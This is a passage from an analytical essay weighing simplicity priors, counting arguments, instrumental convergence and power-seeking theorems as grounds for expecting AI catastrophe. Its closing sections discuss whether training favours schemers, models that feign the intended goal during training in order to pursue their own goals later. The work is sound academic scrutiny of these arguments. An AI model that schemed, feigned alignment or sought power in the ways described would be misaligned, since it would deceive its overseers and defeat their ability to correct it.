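Hubinger described his prior as indifference across all infinite strings of bits. He regarded this as a precise notion from computer science that doesn't let people divide up the possibilities however they like. Belrose replied that the phrase was "a misnomer". She argued that no probability measure that adds up to 1 could give every infinite string equal probability, and that a prior that gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs contains substantive assumptions about what is likely.

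Hubinger answered that Belrose had misunderstood the derivation, which assumes only that each new bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The exponential weights follow from that assumption. Belrose said that she knew the derivation but still wouldn't call the result indifference, because requiring programs to halt creates a strong bias towards short ones. She allowed that this might be a disagreement about words.

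Fair coin tosses give every infinite tape the same probability, zero, just as a uniform choice between 0 and 1 gives every point a probability of zero. But so does a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, although with that coin a tape is 729 times as likely to begin with 111 as with 000. The fair coin differs in that it makes all beginnings of the same length equally likely. In the example with 20-bit strings, the simpler behaviour was 128 times as likely even though we didn't discard any strings for failing to halt, so the bias toward simplicity doesn't come only from the requirement to halt.

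Hubinger is right that fair coin tosses favour short programs without an added penalty for length. The same distribution is uniform over tapes and unequal over programs. But Belrose is right that the prior includes substantive assumptions, because somebody decided to be indifferent over tapes and chose the machine that reads them. Bertrand's chord problem raised the same difficulty. There, if we know that someone spins a pointer to pick the endpoints, we know which quantity to treat as uniform. No developer builds an AI by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine, so these choices need some other defence.

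One possible defence is that any prior over an endless list of programs has to favour short ones eventually. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing argument for something like the universal prior. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 0.1% or more. Any program longer than all of those must have a probability below 0.1%. The same reasoning works for any threshold, however small.

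As Carlsmith recognises, however, "eventually" can be a very long way off. A prior could give longer programs more weight up to a length of a trillion bits and only then begin to decline. It would satisfy the argument while reversing the usual preference among all the programs anyone is likely to write. The argument also gives no reason for the weight to halve with each bit, rather than fall faster or more slowly.

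### Any prior can look like a length prior

Kraft's inequality has a converse that makes the choice of language even more important. If a set of lengths satisfies the inequality, some self-delimiting code has those lengths. We can therefore start from almost any probabilities and build a language that gives the probable hypotheses short descriptions.

Suppose that someone gives four hypotheses, A to D, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If they name A "0", B "10", C "110" and D "111", their opinion becomes a length prior. Someone who thinks D the most likely and A among the least likely can swap those two names, and their opinion becomes a length prior too. Both can truthfully claim to favour the hypothesis with the shortest description. (When the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, rounding the lengths up costs less than one bit per hypothesis.)

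Belrose and Pope argue that a short description implies a high probability if the language is efficient, meaning it gives short encodings to likely hypotheses. But then "simple" is just another word for "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to work out which hypothesis is likely. In the comments on their essay, Belrose added that she always uses "simple" relative to someone's prior, whereas Hubinger seemed to treat Kolmogorov complexity as its only meaning.

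Hubinger acknowledged that we have to choose a machine. He proposed picking one whose prior over programs would generalise well in practice, since we know that machine learning does. This is a sensible way to model learning, but the choice then rests on evidence about trained networks, and the fairness of the coins contributes little to it.

### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters. Because universal machines can imitate one another, machine A can run any program written for machine B if it first reads an interpreter, a program that makes it behave like B. If the interpreter has *c* bits, then for every output *x*:

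> complexity of *x* on A ≤ complexity of *x* on B + *c*

This is the invariance theorem. The constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on the output. A second interpreter gives a bound in the opposite direction, so changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant. For an output with a complexity of a billion bits, a constant of 100 bits is negligible.

For probabilities, though, 100 bits is a lot. Each bit is a factor of 2, so the theorem allows an output's probability to differ between the machines by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the constant is 100 bits in both directions, one hypothesis might gain while its rival loses, and the odds between them could change by a factor of up to about 10⁶⁰. These factors are upper limits, and for many pairs of hypotheses the two machines may give nearly the same odds. One hundred bits is also very little code, about 14 characters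 at seven bits each, which is shorter than the Python program that prints a million ones.

Evidence can overcome a low prior probability. Suppose the true hypothesis starts 100 bits behind a false one. After 100 observations that are each twice as probable under the true hypothesis, the two are equally probable, and after ten more the true one is about 1,000 times as probable as the false one. This is why Solomonoff induction, according to Arbital, makes only a bounded amount of error relative to the best computable predictor, even over infinite time.

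Carlsmith compares such assurances to a student who didn't hand in her homework and says she would have finished it in a finite amount of time. The size of the number matters, and he sees no obvious reason to expect it to be small for most pairs of machines, since a universal machine can be as convoluted as its designer likes. One could even design the machine so that its shortest programs predict that a desk is about to turn into an elephant.

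In arguments about AI risk, the evidence may not distinguish between the models being compared. Two models might give the same answers throughout training, one because its goal is to be helpful and the other because it is waiting for an opportunity to seize power. The training data then fit both equally well and leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If that ratio comes from the choice of universal machine, more data of the same kind won't correct it.

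### Bad machines and Occam's razor

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) showed that a bad choice of universal prior can keep an agent from ever correcting a false belief. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which uses a universal prior over possible environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed priors under which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from some chosen policy will lead to a "hell" in which it never gets any reward again. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that the belief is false.

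A pure predictor doesn't fall into this trap, because it sees the next observation whatever it believes. An agent's beliefs affect which observations it gets, so a bad prior can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of machine. Their result shows that universality alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave with an ordinary prior, because they chose these priors to cause trouble.

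In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2016) rejects an argument that the universal prior justifies Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictor prefers simplicity and provably converges on the truth for any computable source of data, so preferring simplicity must be a reliable method. Sterkenburg replies that rewriting the predictor as a Bayesian average over hypotheses shows that it converges because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight. Other positive weights would also lead to convergence, though perhaps after more mistakes. On his account, the method really assumes that the data come from a source that a computer could in principle model, and this assumption about the world does not justify a preference for simplicity.

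Carlsmith doubts even that assumption. He argues that a prior that is supposed to come before all evidence shouldn't exclude worlds that no computer could simulate, as the universal prior does by giving them no weight. He still finds the universal prior attractive as an ideal, but he doesn't think anyone has made a compelling case for using it in its standard form.

### Choosing the language

Allowing only reasonable machines, such as ones that read an ordinary programming language, would exclude rigged machines, and the interpreters between the remaining machines might be fairly short. But "reasonable" here seems to mean "simple", and measuring simplicity by program length requires another machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also consider it difficult to justify singling out any computer as the most basic.

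The difficulty came up in the comments on the essay *counting arguments in ai safety*. A commenter imagined giving AIXI a goal by drawing a random string that encodes one, with shorter strings more likely. The commenter would have bet at 999,999 to 1 that the resulting AI would not be devoted to making anime cat-girls, because making that goal likely would require building a lot of information into the weights. The essay's author replied that there is probably no privileged way to encode goals, and so no definite answer, but conceded that some encodings look stranger than others.

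Both have a point. Odds of a million to one correspond to about 20 bits, but the cat-girl goal would have a probability of at least one in eight in a language that has a three-bit name for it. Anyone describing that language in an ordinary one would have to spell out what the short name means, and this is the extra information the commenter had in mind. But the length of that explanation depends on the language it is written in, and a defender of the strange language could say that ours contains extra information about whatever our short words refer to.

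A uniform prior and a simplicity prior may therefore differ only in the space they are defined over. Someone who spreads weight evenly over long strings, in a language that allows padding, ends up favouring behaviours with short programs, and a length prior can be described as a uniform choice of tapes. If two people using these priors reach different conclusions about what a random AI would do, they should compare the languages in which they write their programs or goals.

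The invariance theorem helps with that comparison when the gap in description length is large. If one kind of program is 10,000 bits shorter than another, it stays shorter in any language for which the interpreters in both directions take fewer than 5,000 bits each, so the conclusion holds across a wide family of languages. If the gap is only 7 bits, as in the 20-bit example, a change of language that shortens the longer program by 4 bits and lengthens the shorter one by 4 reverses their order.

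## Whether the danger lies in the set of plans that succeed

Bensinger's argument about a plan drawn at random uses a length prior, so the objection that an infinite list has no uniform prior doesn't apply to it. He also says the result holds in any existing formal language. If he is right, enough of the plans that achieve a very hard task are lethal that we should expect an AI capable of the task to be dangerous, even if we know little about how it makes decisions.

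### Bensinger's premises

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a plan is any sequence of actions that pushes the world toward a state that is hard to reach. Thoughts and written text count as actions too. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that it is possible to write, with shorter plans more likely.
2. We learn only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. Bensinger's example is inventing a fast emulation of a human brain.
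3. Carrying out the plan would then very probably kill everyone.
4. In the ways that matter, current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses.

If all of this is true, an AI that can invent brain emulation will probably kill everyone in the process, unless its developers find a way to make it plan differently.

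Bensinger expects the plan to be lethal because a task this hard usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do a lot of damage. The plan is also more likely to work if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. People are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI, and they need food, water and air that could be used for the plan instead. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" rather than in some obscure property of agents.

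The general idea behind this is instrumental convergence, the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. The article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that advanced aliens had built it before we knew what it was for, because many possible goals would lead them to build something like it.

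### The size of mind design space

An older claim by Yudkowsky often informs this debate. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he maps possible minds, with all of humanity as a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. The dot is surrounded by minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, then by everything those minds might grow into, and then by all other minds. He suggests that two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia, so asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question.

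Yudkowsky's map of possible minds includes no probabilities, and neither does his count of trillion-bit minds in the same essay. He says that for almost any consistent property we can imagine, some possible mind has it, and that what a mind does therefore depends on how it is made. If so, some possible mind would invent brain emulation without hurting anybody, and another would kill everyone along the way. Bensinger makes the much stronger claim that lethal plans get nearly all the probability once we apply a length prior and condition on the plan succeeding.

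### Short plans and successful plans

Bensinger gives reasons for thinking that most successful plans are lethal, but he doesn't estimate how much weight each kind has. One of his reasons is that gathering resources and removing threats makes success likelier. When we aren't sure whether a plan would work, learning that it does multiplies its prior weight by its chance of success:

> weight after learning of success ∝ 2^(−length) × chance of success

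Suppose a lethal plan has a 90% chance of working and a harmless one has a 30% chance. Learning that the plan worked triples the odds in favour of the lethal one. But if the lethal plan is two bits longer, the length prior more than cancels this. If it is 20 bits longer, the harmless plan is about 350,000 times as probable. A higher chance of success therefore can't by itself make lethal plans dominate, unless harmless plans almost never work or lethal plans are no longer than harmless ones.

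One commenter on Bensinger's essay could not see why lethal plans would dominate a draw that favours simplicity if we only keep the plans that succeed. The commenter guessed that a lethal plan might have more small variations that still work. This would make drawing a lethal plan more likely, because the variations' weights add up. A thousand variations of equal length would make up for about ten bits of extra length.

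The steps that kill people might also add no bits to a plan. A plan with no instructions about people could still wipe them out, for instance by covering the world's farmland with computers, because it has no instruction to leave the farmland alone. The harmless plan would then be longer, since it would have to specify what to protect. The number of extra bits depends on the language in which the plans are written.

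A more basic problem is that the short successful plans might be programs that search for instructions. Full instructions for inventing brain emulation would be very long, while a program that searches for them might be quite short. If the instructions take a million bits and the search program takes 10,000, the search program has 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. The search program stays shorter in any other programming language, provided that an interpreter for each language written in the other takes fewer than 495,000 bits.

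So the draw would mostly return short programs that do their reasoning when run. A commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* made this point, agreeing that a random successful plan would probably kill everyone, but only because it would amount to "run this sketchy python program on your cluster, then do what it says". The program would create an extremely intelligent AI, and following that AI's advice would be what killed everyone. The commenter therefore called the argument mostly circular, since believing that the plan is dangerous requires already believing that such an AI is.

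One might reply on Bensinger's behalf that the argument is not completely circular, because his points about resources and threats also apply to whatever plans a search program finds. But we would then need to know what short search programs look for and which of their results they act on. A program that returns the first plan that works might differ in length by only a few bits from one that returns the first plan that works and leaves people alive. When the difference is that small, the choice of programming language can determine which program is more probable.

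### The task and the planner

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from "success-conditioned convergence", the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger draws from plans, so his claim is about success-conditioned convergence, although he calls it instrumental convergence.

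Turner's view is that the world determines which plans are available and how likely each one is to work, and the AI determines which plan it picks. He thinks that people who locate the danger in the task have quietly assumed a particular kind of planner, one that always picks the plan with the highest chance of success. Turner writes this as:

> planner(Plans) = the plan *p* in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*)

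Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 95% chance of success and the best safe one has an 80% chance. This planner picks the dangerous plan. A planner that refuses to consider unsafe plans picks the safe one and accepts a chance of success that is 15 percentage points lower. Turner calls this difference the alignment tax. Its size is a fact about the world, unlike an AI's willingness to accept it, which depends on the AI. If safe plans are easy to find and work just as well, the tax is zero and any danger comes from the AI.

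Turner includes goals, habits of thought and search methods in an AI's "psychology". A commenter observed that he was using the word for a prior over policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), so a perfect safety constraint means giving every unsafe policy a probability of zero. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement one about priors. Bensinger specifies one prior, and Turner points out that an AI averse to lying would have another.

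This doesn't show that AIs will plan safely, and Turner doesn't say it does. He allows that it is reasonable to conjecture that optimising hard for success produces planners that select dangerous plans, partly because unsafe plans are so common. Competition could also push developers toward AIs that don't accept the tax. But that would be an argument about developers and the AIs they choose, and we can't settle it by looking at which plans succeed.

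### Whether an AI plans like a random draw

In a footnote to *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger concedes that neither a random plan nor a civilisation of human geniuses approximates a machine-learning system particularly well. He argues that we trust everyday plans because they are weak or because they come from human brains, and that AIs lack human brains and won't stay weak. He thinks this also applies to AIs trained to imitate people, since a program can model clouds without being a cloud. He expects most ways of imitating humans extremely well to look nothing like a human inside.

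Pope had asked which prior Bensinger meant and how it differed from the one behind human learning. A commenter called dxu replied that knowing the two differ might be enough, without a precise description of how, because an arbitrary inductive bias unlike our own is unlikely to produce the kinds of plans we do. Pope answered that people's inductive biases also differ from one another without making everyone's values hopelessly opposed, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases.

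A commenter who sided with dxu suggested that Bensinger restate his argument in terms of the distribution that human plans come from, which has special features due to our biology and culture. In this version, large neural networks will lack those features, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ from each other. The commenter thought that anyone who still expects things to be fine has the burden of proof.

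I think the restatement may improve the argument, since it concerns the distribution that training produces rather than an imaginary draw. But it mostly supports the conclusion that AI plans will be unfamiliar. A chess program can play moves that no person would consider, yet endanger no one. To conclude that the plans will be lethal, we still need the claim that most unfamiliar plans for very hard tasks are lethal, which the draw was meant to establish. The word "arbitrary" in dxu's reply also matters, because developers don't choose an inductive bias or a training set arbitrarily.

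Pope's argument is also incomplete. He had cited a paper suggesting that training favours solutions that cluster together in parameter space. Another commenter replied that training is still a random draw from low-loss parameter settings, only with a different prior, and asked him to show that this prior makes disaster less likely. Neither Pope nor dxu showed that a particular prior leads mostly to safe plans or mostly to lethal ones.

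The commenters then disagreed about how humanlike language models are. One described them as distillations of human thought, because training one network on another's output tends to copy the other network. An opponent objected that a Solomonoff predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data and still represent the world quite differently from people. The first commenter accepted that sharing our picture of the world isn't enough for safety, since two AIXI agents with identical beliefs but different reward functions might well kill each other. But human text also contains plans and value judgements, and a network can pick these up by imitating it, so developers have some control through their choice of data.

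Another suggestion was to ask such a model to predict how a human would do the task, and then follow that plan. The plan would probably be one that people are likely to think of, and such plans are very different from the full set of plans that would work. This could make a large difference for tasks that people sometimes manage. But if people would almost never succeed, keeping only the predicted plans that work would select very unusual ones, and we would know less about them.

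According to *Foom & Doom 2*, the answer depends on the training method. The paper argues that helpful and honest behaviour is easy to get from today's language models because they learn by imitation. It predicts that future AIs will rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that this will lead them to treat people as a resource to exploit. If that is correct, we may learn little from present models about the distribution of plans that later ones will produce.

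### Random programs and written programs

In an older online exchange, someone used the same kind of reasoning to argue that building AI would cause a catastrophe, because an AI with almost any goals would cause one. A critic replied that this reasoning would also prove that computer programs will crash, since almost any program does. Another participant said it would prove that books are gibberish, since almost every string of characters is. People don't write books by choosing strings at random, so a defender of the argument has to add that a first attempt at a readable book, or a safe AI, will almost certainly fail.

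A third participant accepted the comparison and said that most programs *do* crash, but we rarely see it because programmers test and fix their programs before anyone else uses them. Nobody would have the chance to fix an AI that tries to take over the world the first time it runs. The critic expected the first intelligent machines to be stupid, and thought developers would have better testing tools by the time they built clever ones.

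The critic used "most programs" to mean most of all possible programs, nearly all of which are useless, while the reply used it to mean most first drafts by competent programmers. The crash rate of those drafts is much better evidence about AI, since it already reflects people's efforts to get things right. Testing improves on the drafts by removing programs that fail, but only when the failure shows up in a test and leaves someone around to correct it, so a harmful AI that behaves well during testing would get through.

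### When almost every prior agrees

Someone could accept that AIs don't draw plans from Bensinger's distribution and still argue that the exact distribution hardly matters, because nearly every reasonable prior gives a bad result. The commenter who discussed map projections in May 2026 made this argument. The commenter imagined a transformer with a quadrillion layers and claimed that some fraction of all its possible parameter settings would give a superintelligence, and that a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

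The map essay called this a more reasonable starting point than AIXI, and the reply about clever animals with legs was a response to this version of the argument.

In the commenter's own illustration, the starting estimate settles little. The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but raised it to about 20% for a network built on a pretrained language model and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter said that these were just the first numbers to come to mind, and that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the estimate.

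Moving from one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ to about even odds takes some 33,000 bits, which is what about 4,700 characters of text hold at seven bits each. Typing at random would almost never produce a particular essay of that length, yet people write such essays every day. Language models train on trillions of words, which is more than enough information. The difficulty is that the data may not distinguish friendly networks from ones that only pretend to be friendly.

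Agreement among priors is also weaker evidence when they all leave out the same thing. Uniform and length priors in many languages would agree that a random program is very unlikely to be a working web browser, because none of them accounts for the programmers who write browsers. Priors that leave out training can agree about AI for the same reason.

Bensinger quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky gave the most general form of the argument from ignorance. Yudkowsky suggested that the less we trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the Solar System to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no such arrangements contain humans. He offered this as an intuition pump rather than a fully valid argument. Almost no random arrangements contain bicycles either, but we can be confident that bicycles will exist next year because we know something about what makes and destroys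 them.

Yudkowsky's partner in the conversation, Aryeh Englander, was instead asking about uncertainty over which model of the situation is right. Suppose one model gives a 99% chance of disaster and another gives 10%. Someone who finds them equally credible should put the chance at 54.5%. Yudkowsky replied that people with optimistic theories would turn up whether or not a project was doomed, so their presence is no evidence of success. He is right that counting optimists proves little. But Englander had said the models need weighting, and if an optimistic model deserves weight on its merits, it should lower the estimate however many people believe it.

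### Goals drawn at random

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) prove a result that holds across a very broad family of priors. They study agents that always take the best action for their reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can go left, where the only possible outcome is A, or right, where it can choose between B and C. Its reward depends only on the final outcome. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes. Going left is best in the two where A gets the highest reward, and going right is best in the other four. If A stands for being switched off, and B and C for things the agent could do while it stays on, then staying on is best for two-thirds of the assignments.

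The general theorem does not require a uniform distribution over reward functions. We can take any distribution and shuffle which outcomes get which rewards. If the environment has the right kind of symmetry, in at least half of the shuffled versions the action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative.

This is a form of robustness, but it counts every shuffled version equally, and developers don't choose goals by shuffling. Suppose they make the agent favour outcome A with a probability of 90%, with 5% each for B and C. Shuffling these probabilities gives versions in which A has 90% a third of the time and 5% otherwise. Going right is 95% likely to be best in two-thirds of the versions, but only 10% likely to be best in the version the developers produced. The theorem is true in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which version we are in.

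Turner no longer thinks we can learn much about trained systems from the result. He now regards it as an irrelevant counting argument, and believes he spent thousands of hours on such theorems because he wrongly assumed that training with rewards produces agents that try to maximise reward. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* he still accepts the mathematics. His theorems give conditions under which an agent's way of turning goals into actions leads to power-seeking, and optimal planning meets those conditions. Whether a trained network meets them is an empirical question.

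In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) also considered agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that such agents, when rational, lean on average toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He didn't find a general tendency toward the other strategies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. The difference from Turner's theorem may be partly one of emphasis, since both find a preference for keeping options open.

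A preference for more options is also much weaker than a willingness to take over the world. More money would help with almost any ambition, but few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most people object to it. Thorstad argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a stronger version of instrumental convergence than any of the leading defences establishes. Someone could reply that superhuman AIs, unlike bank robbers, would face little risk in seizing power. That depends on what the AIs are able to do, and they might still object to seizing power even if the risk were low.

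### What strong selection does to the prior

In Bensinger's draw, a plan either succeeds or fails, but developers often train models with rewards that come in degrees. Does strong enough selection for reward make the starting distribution irrelevant?

A standard formula helps here. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of plans before selection, such as the output distribution of a pretrained language model, and let *r* be the reward for a plan. Suppose training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from *p*₀. The penalty is a number *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(*p*/*p*₀) under the new distribution *p*. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one plan to another can't improve the total, so *r* − *b* ln(*p*/*p*₀) must be the same for every plan. Rearranging this gives:

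> *p* ∝ *p*₀ × exp(*r*/*b*)

Selection multiplies the odds of a harmful plan relative to a harmless one by exp(*d*/*b*), where *d* is the harmful plan's advantage in reward. The table starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the harmful plan.

| Harmful plan's advantage in reward | Odds of harmful to harmless | Probability of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3*b* | 1 to 50 | 2% |
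| 7*b* | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 10*b* | 22 to 1 | 96% |
| 14*b* | 1,200 to 1 | 99.9% |

If the two plans earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however small the penalty is. If the harmful plan earns 7*b* more, the odds become about even, and if it earns 14*b* more, they become about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Selection can therefore overcome initial odds that strongly favour harmless plans, but only if harmful plans earn more.

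As *b* approaches zero, all the probability moves to the plans with the highest reward and is divided among them according to *p*₀. Bensinger's conditioning on success is the special case where successful plans get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The successful plans then tie, so how likely each one is depends only on the prior. If the reward is instead a plan's *chance* of success, there may be no tie, and we get Turner's planner, which always picks the plan most likely to succeed.

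In the earlier example, the dangerous plan had a 95% chance of success and the safe one 80%, a gap of 0.15. If the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the safe plan, a penalty of *b* = 0.1 reduces them to just over 200 to 1. The odds are even when *b* is about 0.022, and at *b* = 0.01 they are more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the dangerous plan. The plans and the starting distribution are the same in all three cases, so the change in odds comes entirely from the strength of selection.

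Under the same formula, selection can also correct a bad starting distribution if the people or programs that assign rewards notice harm and give harmful plans lower rewards. If they can't tell a harmful plan from a harmless one, selection leaves the relative odds of the two unchanged.

Actual training only approximates this optimum. It adjusts parameters that affect many plans at once, so making one plan more likely can change the probability of others that nobody has scored. The model also learns mainly from plans it tries. Under the formula, a harmful plan that starts 10³⁰ times less likely than a harmless one would become equally likely if its reward were 69*b* higher, but a model could make a trillion attempts without producing that plan, and so never be rewarded for it.

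## Whether simplicity favours AIs that scheme

A schemer that plays along perfectly in training earns the same reward as a model with the goal its developers intended. Selecting for reward therefore doesn't change their relative odds, which depend on the prior. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, starts from this case and argues that a preference for simple models would make the schemer the more likely of the two.

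In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith pointed out that the simplicity argument still holds despite the objection that counting functions would wrongly predict that neural networks overfit. If stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids overfitting because it favours models with some property, simplicity is a leading candidate for that property, and schemers might have it too.

### Three kinds of model that pass every test

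Hubinger assumes that developers keep making training harder until only a model that fully understands what they want can score well. He mentions an agent trained in a video game where a gold coin always lay at the right edge of the screen. It learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin around during training would expose the mistake, and he imagines developers changing the training to expose every such mistake.

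Three kinds of model could still score perfectly. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has a pointer to that goal, meaning an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. The third, a schemer, can have almost any long-term goal of its own, and works out that doing what the developers want now will help it pursue that goal later.

Hubinger calls these models Christs, Martin Luthers and Pascals, after an analogy by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Christ wants what God wants, Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Pascal obeys because he fears hell. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* uses the analogy to argue that there is one Christ, a few Luthers and a great many Pascals.

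To compare the models by length, Hubinger divides each into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All three kinds have to understand the world and plan well, so he assumes that they need the same number of bits for those parts. Only the goals differ:

- A model with the intended goal built in needs enough bits to write out the whole goal.
- A model with a pointer needs enough bits to pick out the right source of instructions. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a person hatched the egg.
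- A schemer needs only enough bits for the simplest long-term goal there is.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 200 bits to describe a model with the intended goal built in, 60 to describe one with a pointer to that goal, and 20 to describe a schemer. Under a length prior, the schemer then has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight of the model with the pointer and 2¹⁸⁰ times the weight of the model with the built-in goal. Making the intended goal more complicated lengthens the first two descriptions but not the schemer's, so Hubinger concludes that a length prior should eventually favour scheming.

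The argument is therefore weaker when the training goal is simple. Hubinger guessed in the same talk that language models trained only to predict text would not be deceptive, partly because prediction is a simple goal. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and his co-authors elsewhere treat prediction as roughly as simple as the simplest long-term goals. He is puzzled that they consider prediction much simpler than the goal of getting reward in the current episode.

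### Adding up many goals

The comparison so far uses only the simplest model of each kind, but a length prior gives some weight to every schemer. Suppose 1,024 goals would lead to scheming, and each takes 10 more bits to specify than the intended goal. Each then has 1/1,024 of the intended goal's weight, so together they have the same weight as the intended goal. Comparing only the simplest goal on each side would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 against scheming.

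If all the schemer goals have one length and all the non-schemer goals have another, the odds are:

> odds of scheming = (number of schemer goals / number of non-schemer goals) × 2^(−extra bits in each schemer goal)

With a million schemer goals instead of 1,024, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming, even though every schemer goal is longer than the intended one.

The length of the intended goal limits the odds in favour of schemers, because the weights of all the goals can't add up to more than 1. A 3-bit goal has a weight of 1/8, so schemers can outweigh it by at most 7 to 1. For a 20-bit goal, the limit is about a million to one. Schemers could therefore dominate if the intended goal is complicated, although some of the remaining weight may go to goals that wouldn't lead to scheming.

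Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A list of every possible goal is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness, but the text "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". Byrnes imagines that a model with the unfinished sentence takes its goal from whatever random bits come next in memory. The 1,024 schemer goals could work like this if they all shared an opening of the same length as the intended goal, followed by 10 bits that could take any value. We could then describe them as 1,024 long specifications or as one shorter specification with a blank at the end.

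Finishing Byrnes's sentence takes 12 more characters, or 84 bits at seven bits per character, so leaving it unfinished looks about 10²⁵ times as likely. But most 12-character strings are gibberish, and a model with gibberish for a goal has no reason to scheme. If one string in a billion names a suitable long-term goal, the advantage falls to about 10¹⁶ to 1. It falls much further if the model's goals aren't encoded in English. With a two-character code for helpfulness, finishing the sentence takes 14 bits, and the advantage can't exceed about 16,000 to 1.

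Counting goals can matter a lot even when their weights are unequal, though the reviewer who gave the example of the biased coin doubted this. In the example with 1,024 schemer goals, counting them all moves the odds from 1,024 to 1 against scheming to even. Counting matters much less if a single schemer goal is already far shorter than the intended one.

The reviewer expected simplicity to favour the simplest goal that solves the training problems. Byrnes replied that any goal solves them, since a schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. He added that the simplest goal of all (he suggested "blackness") would obviously be a bad goal for an AI.

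But relying on the simplest goal leads to an odd prediction. Carlsmith points out that if SGD selects very strongly for simplicity, and the route it takes doesn't matter, we should expect schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that happened to be maximising hydrogen, an agent trained entirely on collecting gold coins would end up wanting hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, and most stories about schemers give them a goal related to their training. Training might make some goals simpler to specify by making them prominent, but that would favour the intended goal and the reward, since few things are more prominent in training. Byrnes's version avoids the prediction about hydrogen, since a blank would probably get a different goal in each training run.

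### Whether models have a goal slot

Hubinger's calculation assumes that a model stores its goal in a separate place, often called a goal slot, and has a planner that pursues whatever goal is there.

Belrose and Pope doubt that simplicity favours AIs that scheme, because they think behaviour is more fundamental than goals. They call this view "goal reductionism" (the opposite view is "goal realism"). If an AI is a large collection of habits triggered by different situations, it has no separate part that holds a goal, where a short goal could replace a long one.

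Beren Millidge argues that keeping a planner fully separate from its goal is inefficient, because the planner has to store information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case it is needed for another, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one task.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system needn't lead to scheming. For example, a hospital's planning system might use a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, use a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to cause a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because nothing about training on past cases would make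 the classifier give that plan an extremely low score.

Greenblatt answered that at least some people seem to have internal goals. "Goal slot" may not be a good description of a brain, but he thinks something in a brain could change so that the person coherently pursued different things. People also scheme, whether or not goals can be reduced to behaviour, so anyone who argues that AIs won't have such goals has to explain how AIs differ from people. He was still sympathetic to a narrower version of Belrose and Pope's view, on which the first AIs useful enough to transform society won't have the hidden internal goals that scheming requires.

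The human example shows that a learning process can produce something like a goal slot, but we can't infer from it how often SGD would. The hospital example is also inconclusive, because that system doesn't understand its own training and so couldn't scheme whatever its objective was.

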